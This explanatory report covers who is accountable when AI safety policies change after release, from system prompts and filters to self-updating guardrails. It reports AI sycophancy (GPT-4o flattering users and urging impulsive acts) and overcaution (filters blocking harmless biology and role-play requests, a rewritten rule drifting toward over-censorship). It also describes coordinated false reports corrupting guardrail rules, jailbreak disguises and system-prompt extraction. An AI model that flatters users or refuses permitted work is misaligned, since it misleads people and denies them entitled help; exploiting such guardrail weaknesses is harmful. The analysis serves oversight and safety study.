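# Who is accountable when an AI model's safety policy changes after release

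## Where a safety policy is stored and who can change it

An AI product's safety policy is the set of rules for what the product refuses, what it allows and what it passes to a person. For example, a policy can require a chatbot to refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent, or a bank's assistant to refer a suspected fraud to an employee. Companies test a product under its policy before release and publish some of the results. The policy keeps changing after release, sometimes daily and sometimes without any person making the change, so it is unclear who is accountable for what the product does afterwards. The answer depends largely on where the rules are stored, because different people have access to each place.

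### Inside the model and around it

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can train a safety policy into those weights. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A policy trained into the weights is part of every copy of the model, and changing it requires more training.

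Companies can also apply a policy while the system runs, through safeguards, which are components around the model. A guardrail is a safeguard that screens the system's inputs or outputs with a separate model or rule set. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the commercial reasons for having one: rules in the weights are expensive to update, and once a user has found a way past them, nothing else stops that user. A guardrail can also be small. The one in the paper, which the Chinese company Sangfor sells, has 1.7 billion weights and can run alongside a far larger model.

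Many guardrails are trained models too, so the division is less clean than it sounds. To build a traditional classifier, a model that sorts content into safe and unsafe, staff label thousands of examples under a written policy and train the classifier to reproduce their labels. The classifier is never given the policy text itself, as OpenAI points out, so a new policy requires new examples and another round of training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with the content to check and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so staff can change the policy by editing a document.

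OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy and needs more time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI combines the two methods in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out the sensitive content, and a slower model then reviews it against the written policy. A written policy makes it easier to establish later what the rules were, because it can be dated and compared with earlier versions. A classifier applies whatever policy it learned in training, which may not match the document its makers started from.

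### The places around the model

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights from changes to the system around it, which include new prompts, classifiers, tool access and routing. The paper observes that current governance frameworks concentrate on the weights, while many changes happen in the surrounding system.

The most obvious place to store a safety policy is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts one at the start of every conversation in its apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company updates it periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. So the same model can run under different instructions depending on how a user reaches it. For current models,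 Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt and leaves others unpublished.

Changing a prompt takes little more than access to a text file. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

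Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. On Microsoft's cloud service, where customers can run models from OpenAI and others, classifiers grade each prompt and response for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists four grades (safe, low, medium and high) and a default that blocks anything at medium or above. Every customer may make the filter stricter or looser, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch it off. A customer's software can also attach a filter setting to a single request, which overrides the usual setting. Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API has no such default filter, so a request that passes at one company may be blocked at the other, even when both run the same model.

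The meaning of a filter's blocking threshold depends on what the filter measures. Microsoft's filter grades how severe content is, while Google's filter for its Gemini models grades how likely content is to be unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* warns that these measures can differ, since "The robot punched me" might score as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second describes a worse injury. A customer who sets both services to block "medium and above" has therefore chosen two different policies. Google also leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so the company building the product has to turn them on. Customers cannot change some of Google's other protections, such as those for child safety.

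Safeguards can also store rules. The simplest store is a blocklist of forbidden words. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate one, designed largely at Google, which holds rules in ordinary language, each marked "allow" or "refuse". One rule permits people in confidential professions to share information that is already public. For each request, the software looks up the rules that seem relevant and adds them to the guardrail's instructions. This changes the guardrail's decisions without changing its weights.

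Routing sends a request to one model or another. In mid-2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, came with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A customer could not learn which requests either product would answer by testing the shared weights. For two later models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and show a notice, but API customers have to set up the switching themselves.

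AI agents, which act through other software, need rules about which tools they may use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the program around the model enforces these rules. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt can influence what the model attempts but cannot widen what the program lets it do. An organisation's administrator can add prohibitions that users cannot override and that take effect before any classifier examines the action. For many other actions, the program used to stop and ask the user. Anthropic changed this without changing the model. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on several subscription plans a classifier would check each tool call instead, except for users who had set a different default.

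### How the rules change

Often a person edits the policy. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the biology classifier's rules, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in the company's tests. The xAI employee who altered Grok's prompt also edited a policy by hand, as does a Microsoft customer who moves a filter's slider from medium to high. Such edits may get weeks of expert review or none.

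Software can also propose a change for a person to approve. For example, a program might draft a new rule from a batch of complaints, and an employee would accept or reject it before it took effect. How much control the employee has depends on what they are asked to approve. At Sangfor, staff confirm that a new threat is real, but they don't review the fix. Software writes the training data, retrains the guardrail and returns the new version to service, and staff step in again only if it fails to solve the problem. Ming and colleagues report that this has been the main way of updating Sangfor's guardrail since April 2026.

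A self-updating safeguard changes its own rules, memory or weights without that approval, based on what it encounters in use. The software in *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) writes, tightens, loosens and merges guardrail rules, and restores the old set if a test score falls. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that expands its stored knowledge of attacks "without human intervention", at intervals its operator chooses. LiSA's software turns users' reports of wrong decisions into new rules.

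The evidence for fully automatic updating comes mostly from experiments. Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on simulated streams of reports, and Broadhurst and colleagues tested Lattice on a public collection of dialogues. Sangfor's system, which runs in a commercial product, is partly supervised. Even when updating is fully automatic, people are still accountable for switching it on and for choosing the test that a new rule has to pass.

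### The parties

Six parties can affect the policy of a finished product.

| Party | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights, and any safeguards it runs itself | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Guardrail supplier | The guardrail's rules, training data and weights | Sangfor |
| Company selling the finished system | The system prompt, thresholds and tool permissions, and the choice of model and guardrail | A maker of recruitment software |
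| Hosting company | Default filters, and how far customers may loosen them | Microsoft |
| Deployer | Whatever settings the seller leaves open | A bank or a retailer |
| Users | Nothing directly, but their reports can lead to new rules or training data | The retailer's recruiters |

The EU AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in professional activity. A "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. One company often fills several of these roles. Microsoft hosts other companies' models and supplies the filter that screens them, and Anthropic develops Claude and sells it as a finished app.

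Users have no access to the settings, but companies use their reports to find problems. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its safeguards, and Sangfor learns of gaps from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling-related requests getting through. These reports can be misleading because users may disagree with one another, misjudge what went wrong or present a preference as a safety concern, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The reports are probably also skewed. Users have reason to complain when a harmless request fails but not when they get a harmful answer they wanted, so complaints from individual users will tend to reveal more of a safeguard's excessive refusals than its lapses.

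### What "accountable" can mean

Accountability can mean having to explain what changed, when and why. xAI gave such an explanation for Grok and promised new checks on prompt changes. Accountability can also mean having a legal duty, such as to test a product, keep records or report an incident. A company can breach such a duty even if nobody is harmed. Finally, it can mean paying for harm, either because a court orders damages or because a contract shifts the cost from one business to another.

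The burdens of explaining, testing and compensating can fall on different parties. For example, a guardrail supplier may be the only company able to explain a new rule, while the law makes the seller of the finished system responsible for testing and the seller's insurer compensates the injured person. A company that gives a full and honest explanation can still owe no compensation.

### An invented example: the recruitment tool

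In this invented example, a software company makes a tool that ranks job applicants. It builds the tool on a general-purpose model, which another firm developed and a hosting company runs, and buys the guardrail from a specialist supplier. It sells the combined product under its own name.

The guardrail contains a written rule that forbids the model from using information about an applicant's health or pregnancy. It can also add rules to its own memory based on users' reports, without needing anyone's approval. When the software company tests the tool before release, the original rule is in force and pregnancy does not affect the rankings.

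A retailer starts using the tool to hire shop managers. Its recruiters find that the guardrail often stops the model from commenting on gaps in an applicant's career. Some of these gaps were a year of travel or the months after an employer closed down, and the recruiters mark those cases "wrongly blocked". The guardrail uses their reports to form a new rule that career gaps may be discussed, and begins to apply it in the retailer's copy of the tool.

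The model now considers every applicant's career gaps, and the tool gives a lower rank than before to women who left work during pregnancy and returned a year or two later. The model's comments on these women do not contain the word "pregnancy". The original rule is still in the guardrail's memory, the model's weights have not changed since release, and no employee of any of the companies read the new rule before it took effect.

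## How safeguards update themselves in use

The recruitment tool's guardrail turned users' complaints into a rule that no employee had read. Researchers and companies have built real safeguards that change after release, some much less than this one and some much more. In the simplest designs, a person edits the document that a fixed guardrail applies, while in the most far-reaching, software replaces the guardrail's weights. Who starts a change and what the software records about it matter more for accountability than the size of the change.

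### Guardrails that read a policy document

A video-game forum could give OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy on posts about cheating and replace it the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. When the company launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

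Companies run gpt-oss-safeguard on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI does not serve it through its API or ChatGPT. Establishing later which policy was in force on a given day therefore depends on the records kept by the company running the model.

When a policy is long, the guardrail has to find the part that applies. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) splits the policy documents into overlapping passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to the answer under review. One language model then argues that the answer breaks the policy and another defends the answer, usually for two rounds. A third model, the judge, gives two scores from 1 to 3, for how badly the answer breaks the rules and how likely it is to cause harm in practice. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", 4 means "borderline" and anything lower means "safe".

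To test whether changing the policy text changes the rules a model applies, the researchers replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and left the model's weights unchanged. CourtGuard judged 90 of 100 Wikipedia edits correctly. gpt-oss-safeguard also got 90 right, without any debate, and the ordinary model it is based on got 86. In another experiment, CourtGuard started with one safety policy, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Adding OpenAI's usage policies, with no other change, raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.7%.

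CourtGuard is slow because it retrieves passages and generates several rounds of argument. Smaller models sometimes give answers in a format the software cannot process. A guardrail that follows a policy exactly will also follow a bad one, and Suleymanov and colleagues warn that vague or overly broad policies could lead to automated over-censorship.

A more basic worry is that a guardrail may not follow the policy text at all. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by collecting content that broke particular rules in a policy, then deleting only those rules. The content was now acceptable, so a guardrail that followed the policy should have changed its verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. A general-purpose model half its size did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering.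 Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

A guardrail may keep enforcing a rule after the company has repealed it. So a dated policy file is good evidence of the instructions the company gave the guardrail, but weaker evidence of how the guardrail behaved.

Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), the researchers' own design, numbers the rules and gives the number of any broken rule in its verdict, as in "unsafe, policy 7". Its training constantly changes the list of rules so that it cannot rely on their order. On a hard benchmark with shuffled and deleted rules, it was 72.2% accurate, barely ahead of DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%. It scored much higher on a second benchmark, which brought its average to 84.5%.

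LPG saves time by doing its intermediate reasoning in ten numerical internal states instead of words. It takes about 0.75 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 seconds for a small model that writes out its reasoning. An auditor can see which rule LPG cited but cannot read the reasoning that led to it.

### Instructions that a second model rewrites

Gallego (2025), in *MetaSC*, gave the job of writing the policy to a model. The product's own model first answers a request, then criticises its answer against a short safety instruction, and then revises it. A second model, the "meta-critic", receives the whole exchange and writes a new instruction for the next one:

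specₜ₊₁ ~ M(promptₜ, responseₜ, critiqueₜ, revisionₜ, specₜ)

Here "spec" is the safety instruction, *t* counts the exchanges, and M is the meta-critic. The sign "~" means that the new instruction is sampled from M's possible outputs, so the same exchange could produce different wording on another run. In one experiment, the instruction changed as follows.

| Exchanges so far | The instruction, in summary |
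|---|---|
| 0 | "Safety and harmless" |
| 1 | Put safety and harmlessness first: encourage positive dialogue, protect individuals, discourage illegal or unethical activities |
| 2 | The same, but discourage those activities "unequivocally" |
| 5 | Put safety and "ethical conduct" first; discourage whatever breaks the law or harms "individuals or communities" |
| 10 | Put "ethical standards" first; "unequivocally reject" whatever breaks the law or poses "risks to well-being" |

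Between the first exchange and the tenth, the rule's wording changed from "discourage" to "reject", and its scope grew to cover anything that poses a risk to well-being. Read literally, it now applies to a question about mountaineering, though nobody decided to extend it that far. Gallego's prompt for the meta-critic may partly explain the change, because it always includes the claim that the previous critique and revision "were insufficient", however good they were.

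Gallego tested the method on 52 jailbreaks, requests written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The scores below are the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, classed as safe. All the models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

| Model | Fixed system prompt | Fixed self-critique | Rewriting stopped after 10 exchanges | Rewriting throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
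| Hermes 3 405B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

This test contained only attacks, so it could not show whether the growing instruction also made the models refuse harmless requests. MetaSC does not check whether a new instruction is better than the old one. Stopping after ten exchanges lowered the score by at most 0.03 on five of the six models, so as a precaution, a company could let the software rewrite the instruction ten times, have an employee read the result, and then freeze it.

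### Rules made from user reports

Google's LiSA, which stores rules marked "allow" or "refuse", is the closest real counterpart to the recruitment tool's guardrail. Users report wrong decisions during the day. At the end of each day, a language model drafts up to three general rules from the new reports, and the software merges rules with nearly the same meaning. It also counts the evidence for each rule (*s*, for support) and against it (*c*, for contradiction), and later reports add to these counts.

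A general rule takes effect only when there is enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues treat the rule's reliability, meaning the share of future cases in which it would be right, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Before any evidence arrives, every value is equally likely. Afterwards, a Beta distribution describes how likely each value is, and the rule's confidence score is a cautious reading of that distribution:

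confidence = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

The 5% quantile is the value that the true reliability exceeds with 95% probability. If *s* reports support the rule and none contradict it, the quantile equals the (*s* + 1)th root of 0.05. One supporting report gives 0.22 (the square root), and ten give 0.76 (the eleventh root). With ten supporting reports and one contradiction, the score is the *x* that solves 12*x*¹¹ − 11*x*¹² = 0.05, or about 0.66.

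| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Confidence | In use at the default threshold of 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 0.66 | Yes |

A simple percentage would give the same perfect score to a rule with one favourable report and a rule with ten. The Beta formula distinguishes them, which matters when some reports are wrong.

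Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulations lasting five to ten days, with 50 or 60 cases a day. They measured it by F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100, which is high only if a guardrail catches most harmful requests and blocks few harmless ones. The unadapted guardrail scored 81.8 and LiSA scored 96.2. When the researchers randomly switched 10% of the reported labels between "allow" and "refuse", LiSA still scored 93.3, and with 20% switched it scored 91.7. At the 20% rate, LiSA scored 88.3 with simple percentages instead of the Beta formula, and 85.4 with no threshold.

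The threshold is less strict than it looks because of how LiSA counts the first reports. LiSA puts all of a day's reports into one group, and every "allow" report in the group counts in favour of any new "allow" rule, even if the report concerned something else. If users report five wrongly blocked requests on five unrelated subjects, and no wrongly allowed ones, any "allow" rule that the model drafts that evening starts with five supporting reports and takes effect at once.

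LiSA also writes narrower rules where similar cases have received opposite labels. These rules skip the threshold and need only one case on each side, so they are the part of LiSA least protected against a false report. They also produced most of the improvement in the experiments. Removing them lowered F1 from 96.2 to 93.1, while removing the threshold made almost no difference as long as the reports were accurate.

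LiSA stores each general rule in plain language, along with the identifiers of the reports behind it and the counts for and against it. An investigator could trace a rule back to those reports if the company had kept them.

### Guardrails that test and retrain themselves

Lattice also edits written rules, but it detects errors automatically instead of relying on user complaints. It checks each conversation against its specialised rules and with a general-purpose guardrail. When only the guardrail flags a conversation, Lattice treats this as a gap in its rules, has a model write attacks that exploit the gap, and revises the rules. In one experiment, Lattice built its rules from conversations about social situations, and Broadhurst and colleagues then gave it 100 conversations about ethics. It found eight gaps, generated 24 test attacks and made five changes to the rules, and F1 rose from 86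 to 93.

Lattice keeps or rejects new rules based on F1, a single score across all cases. A new rule could therefore raise F1 while treating one group of people worse. Lattice also cannot find gaps that the general-purpose guardrail misses, as Ming and colleagues point out.

Lattice can generate strange rules. One covers, among other things, bringing weapons to school, underage vaping and unauthorised activities in prisons. The rule presumably mentions prisons because a training conversation did, but a compliance officer could not tell that from reading the rule. Broadhurst and colleagues acknowledge that automatic revision raises questions in regulated fields that require audit trails, and suggest versions that involve humans for high-stakes decisions.

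*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail whose weights change during use. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. The guardrail is a very small language model, with 137 million weights, that measures how far each request lies from its training examples. If the distance passes a set threshold, the software treats the request as a new kind of attack and adjusts a small part of the weights without needing a person's approval. AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best defence against a new attack after two updates, and afterwards it still had an F1 of 85 on familiar requests.

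AdaptiveGuard detects unusual requests, so it can miss harmful ones that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested it on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, its detector never triggered, and AdaptiveGuard scored an F1 of 18.8.

### Sangfor's production system

Sangfor's system, SESG ("self-evolving safety guardrails"), makes the largest changes. It trains a complete new version of the guardrail for each new threat, such as the gambling requests that a bank reported.

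A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat. They learn of new attack techniques from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. To find harmful subjects that nobody has reported yet, the software looks for conversations that differ in meaning from everything in the training data. It alerts the staff only after finding a cluster of at least 30 similar ones, and they decide whether the cluster is a threat, a harmless new trend or noise.

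The staff then write a description of the threat and attach at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. For gambling, they classed coaching people to bet, helping them cheat and encouraging them to gamble as harmful, but not analysing gambling as a social problem, investigating fraud or discouraging people from gambling. What counts as harmful is the most important human decision in the process, because the software applies that definition in every later step.

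Next, three language models from other companies (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful, in around five hours. The harmless examples are written to resemble the harmful ones, so that the guardrail cannot perform well by blocking every mention of betting. The software then spends about three hours checking the examples against the staff's description and selecting from them. It keeps every example that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones. For gambling, it kept 2,740 examples.

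Training takes another six hours. Each round starts again from the original base model and uses the examples kept from all rounds so far. The software then decides what to do with the result:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates new training data.
- If F1 is at least 95, and performance on no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, it releases the new version.
- In all other cases it runs a corrective round of training, which takes about eight hours, and tests again.

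If the system fails twice to handle a threat, a person takes over. The corrective training penalises a missed harmful request more heavily than a wrongly blocked harmless one. This weighting is a safety policy choice, though it is set in the training settings and not in any policy document.

The original guardrail caught 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless ones. The updated version caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them without further help. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data.

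Staff confirm threats, take over failed rounds, and may also carry out a "release review". Ming and colleagues mention in passing that threats have to clear this review, but do not include it in their account of how a round works.

SESG enforces its operators' view of what is harmful. Sangfor's ten categories follow the content rules of the place where it sells the product, and include subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. The same system could enforce almost any other list just as quickly.

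### Who approves a change, and what remains of it

Four questions bring out the differences that matter for accountability.

| Design | What triggers a change? | Who approves it? | What record remains? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, CourtGuard, LPG | A person edits or replaces the policy | Whoever controls the document | The old text, if someone kept it, and the reasons or rule cited in each verdict | Yes, by restoring the old text |
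| MetaSC | Every exchange | Nobody | The series of instructions, if the operator saved it | Yes, if the operator saved it |
| LiSA | User reports | Nobody; general rules need enough evidence | Each rule, with its source reports and counts | Yes; the underlying guardrail never changes |
| Lattice | A disagreement between two automatic checks | Nobody; the test score must not fall | The text of the rules, but not necessarily the reasons for them | Yes, and automatically if the score falls |
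| AdaptiveGuard | A request unlike the training data | Nobody | Altered weights | Only if the operator kept the old weights |
| SESG | Staff confirm a threat | Staff approve the threat; software approves the new version | The staff's description, the training examples and a series of versions | Yes, by returning to the previous version |

In four of the six rows, no person approves individual changes. After an incident, it is fair to ask whether the person who chose the threshold or the test understood what could pass it. With LiSA, for instance, an operator might believe a rule needs five reports on the same subject, when five unrelated ones can be enough.

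SESG changes far more of the guardrail than MetaSC does, but its changes are easier to account for. Sangfor's staff have to write down what the new version should block, and someone can compare the result with that statement. MetaSC changes one sentence at a time, but nobody states what the change is for. AdaptiveGuard is the hardest to examine because people can't tell from the altered weights what rule it now applies.

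Reversing an update can also take more steps than the table suggests. LiSA regularly rebuilds its general rules from stored drafts, so if an operator deletes a rule but not its draft, the rule can return. Engineers at Sangfor would have to withdraw the version trained on a bad batch of examples and also remove the batch from the training data. Restoring an old version also doesn't reverse decisions already made, so the women whom the recruitment tool ranked too low would stay rejected until someone reopened their applications.

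### The case for speed, and the risk of bad feedback

Companies have good reason to update safeguards quickly. Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it blocked 72%. When they disguised the same requests in three ways its training had not covered, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. Before SESG, Sangfor's staff could handle three or four new threats a month, so customers could go weeks with a gap that attackers already knew about.

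Slow updates hurt ordinary users too. Sangfor's original guardrail wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests in its role-play test because it associated role-play with attacks. After the update for role-play attacks, it wrongly blocked 1.7%.

These arguments are strongest for security threats, where attackers adapt quickly and people mostly agree on what the guardrail should block. They are weaker when people disagree about what the policy should be. A recruiter who reports that a tool should be allowed to discuss career gaps is expressing a view about hiring, and acting on it within a day has no obvious safety benefit.

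Automatic updating also lets a single error affect many later decisions. Kim and colleagues tested another method that turned reports into general rules without waiting for evidence to build up. Its F1 fell from 93.6 with accurate reports to 85.7 with 20% of the labels flipped. LiSA was much less affected, but the errors in that experiment were random and independent. If each report independently has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, five reports will all be wrong about once in 3,000 times, whereas five people who agree to submit the same false report will produce five wrong reports on the first attempt.

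Reporters can also skew LiSA's evidence without meaning to. Colleagues in one department often share a mistaken belief, and if five of them complain, LiSA's formula counts their complaints as five separate pieces of evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, which their simulations did not cover.

LiSA allows separate thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" rules, so an operator can require more evidence before a rule loosens the policy. A general rule needs ten supporting reports with no contradictions at a threshold of 0.75, and 28 at 0.90. A higher threshold for "allow" rules would slow an attacker down, but it would not apply to narrow rules, and Kim and colleagues have not shown how well separate thresholds work in practice.

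MetaSC is exposed in a different way, because the meta-critic, the model that writes the rules, receives the user's request as part of its input. Gallego's experiments used attacks designed to get a harmful answer, and did not test attempts to influence how the rules are rewritten.

Sangfor deliberately keeps a human check, which takes only about two hours per threat, to make the system hard to corrupt with false evidence. The check should stop an invented threat from entering the training data. It offers less protection when the threat is real but the new version of the system also blocks legitimate customers, because staff approve the description of the threat before that version exists.

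## How AI companies change safeguards after release

Sangfor has published its update procedure step by step, but the largest AI developers have not published theirs. Outsiders know about those procedures from blog posts, statements to journalists and system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained some changes in detail, usually after a complaint or an incident.

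### System prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps and keeps old versions online. In September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found a separate page for each model. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5 had the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and an updated one of 18 January 2026, so anyone could compare them. But Willison noted that the collection leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work. In late November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged on its index page that the published text is only the version for some chats with web search turned off.

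When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it greatly expanded the child safety section in these prompts and added guidance on disordered eating and on users who demand a yes-or-no answer about a contested topic, according to a summary on daily.dev. The index page gives no information about who approves such changes or what tests come first.

OpenAI keeps some rules in the prompt so that it can change them quickly. For example, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a model that operates a computer and has to ask the user before taking certain risky actions. OpenAI trained the model to follow a confirmation policy, but put the policy in the system message. Companies that use the API can supply their own version.

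The public has sometimes seen OpenAI's prompts only because someone extracted them. Willison (2025) asked in April whether anyone had ChatGPT's prompts from before and after a recent change, which OpenAI had made in a hurry to contain a faulty update. A well-known jailbreaker had obtained both versions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the order of events.

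| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended; late that night, changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

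The interim prompt reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. This makes the cause of the problem less clear, since both the earlier prompt and the model's training may have contributed. The earlier prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's explanation a few days later focused on training. The company had begun rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI evidently didn't think a new prompt was enough, since it withdrew the model as well.

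Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. People at OpenAI approved the update despite the testers' warning because of the users' reactions, and the company later called this the wrong decision.

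The company then promised several changes to its release process:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its experts' impressions.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a new version first.
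- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not done this for the April update because it expected the effect to be small.

### Staged releases and new versions

A company can limit the damage from a bad release by first giving the model to a small group. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, to a few trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the US government had requested this limit. OpenAI published the full system card on 9 July.

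On 6 August, OpenAI put newer versions of its Sol and Luna models into ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex kept the older versions under the same names, so the system card for the new versions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them by month, as "July" and "August". OpenAI applied the same safeguards to both versions.

In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new Sol's answers complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model anyway. It reported that its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

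That is uncomfortably close to the reasoning OpenAI had rejected a year earlier, when it said that good results with users should not override other warning signs. In OpenAI's favour, the conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new score was still above the 85.2% scored by a version that ChatGPT had used in May. OpenAI also published the drop on the day of the release. But it gave no minimum score for this test, so outsiders cannot tell how large a drop would have stopped the launch.

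OpenAI also adds to system cards after publishing them. It updated the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026, a day after the card appeared, to describe the safeguards on the API. The GPT-5.6 card has a change log and an addition dated 3 August about a new testing method. By late November, the documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included October updates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI describes some other changes elsewhere. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a blog post, describes updates that help ChatGPT notice when a risk builds up over time. A customer who wants a full history of a product's safeguards therefore has to look in several places, and may still not find every change.

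### Filters that start strict

Anthropic and OpenAI both launched their mid-2026 models with filters that they expected to loosen. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a user has to get well past its boundary to reach anything dangerous. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce wrongly blocked requests later.

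OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6. The cybersecurity safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. ChatGPT and Codex users can retry failed requests on a less capable model. OpenAI has said it will keep reducing the effect on harmless requests.

A company can release a model earlier if it starts with strict safeguards. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The risk comes when the company later loosens the filter and has to show that it hasn't let through too much. Before releasing its new biology classifier in August 2026, Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on professional research that could be used for good or harm, such as virology. It published the reduction in blocked requests but no figure for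 how many harmful requests the new version misses, so users have to trust Anthropic about the filter's strength.

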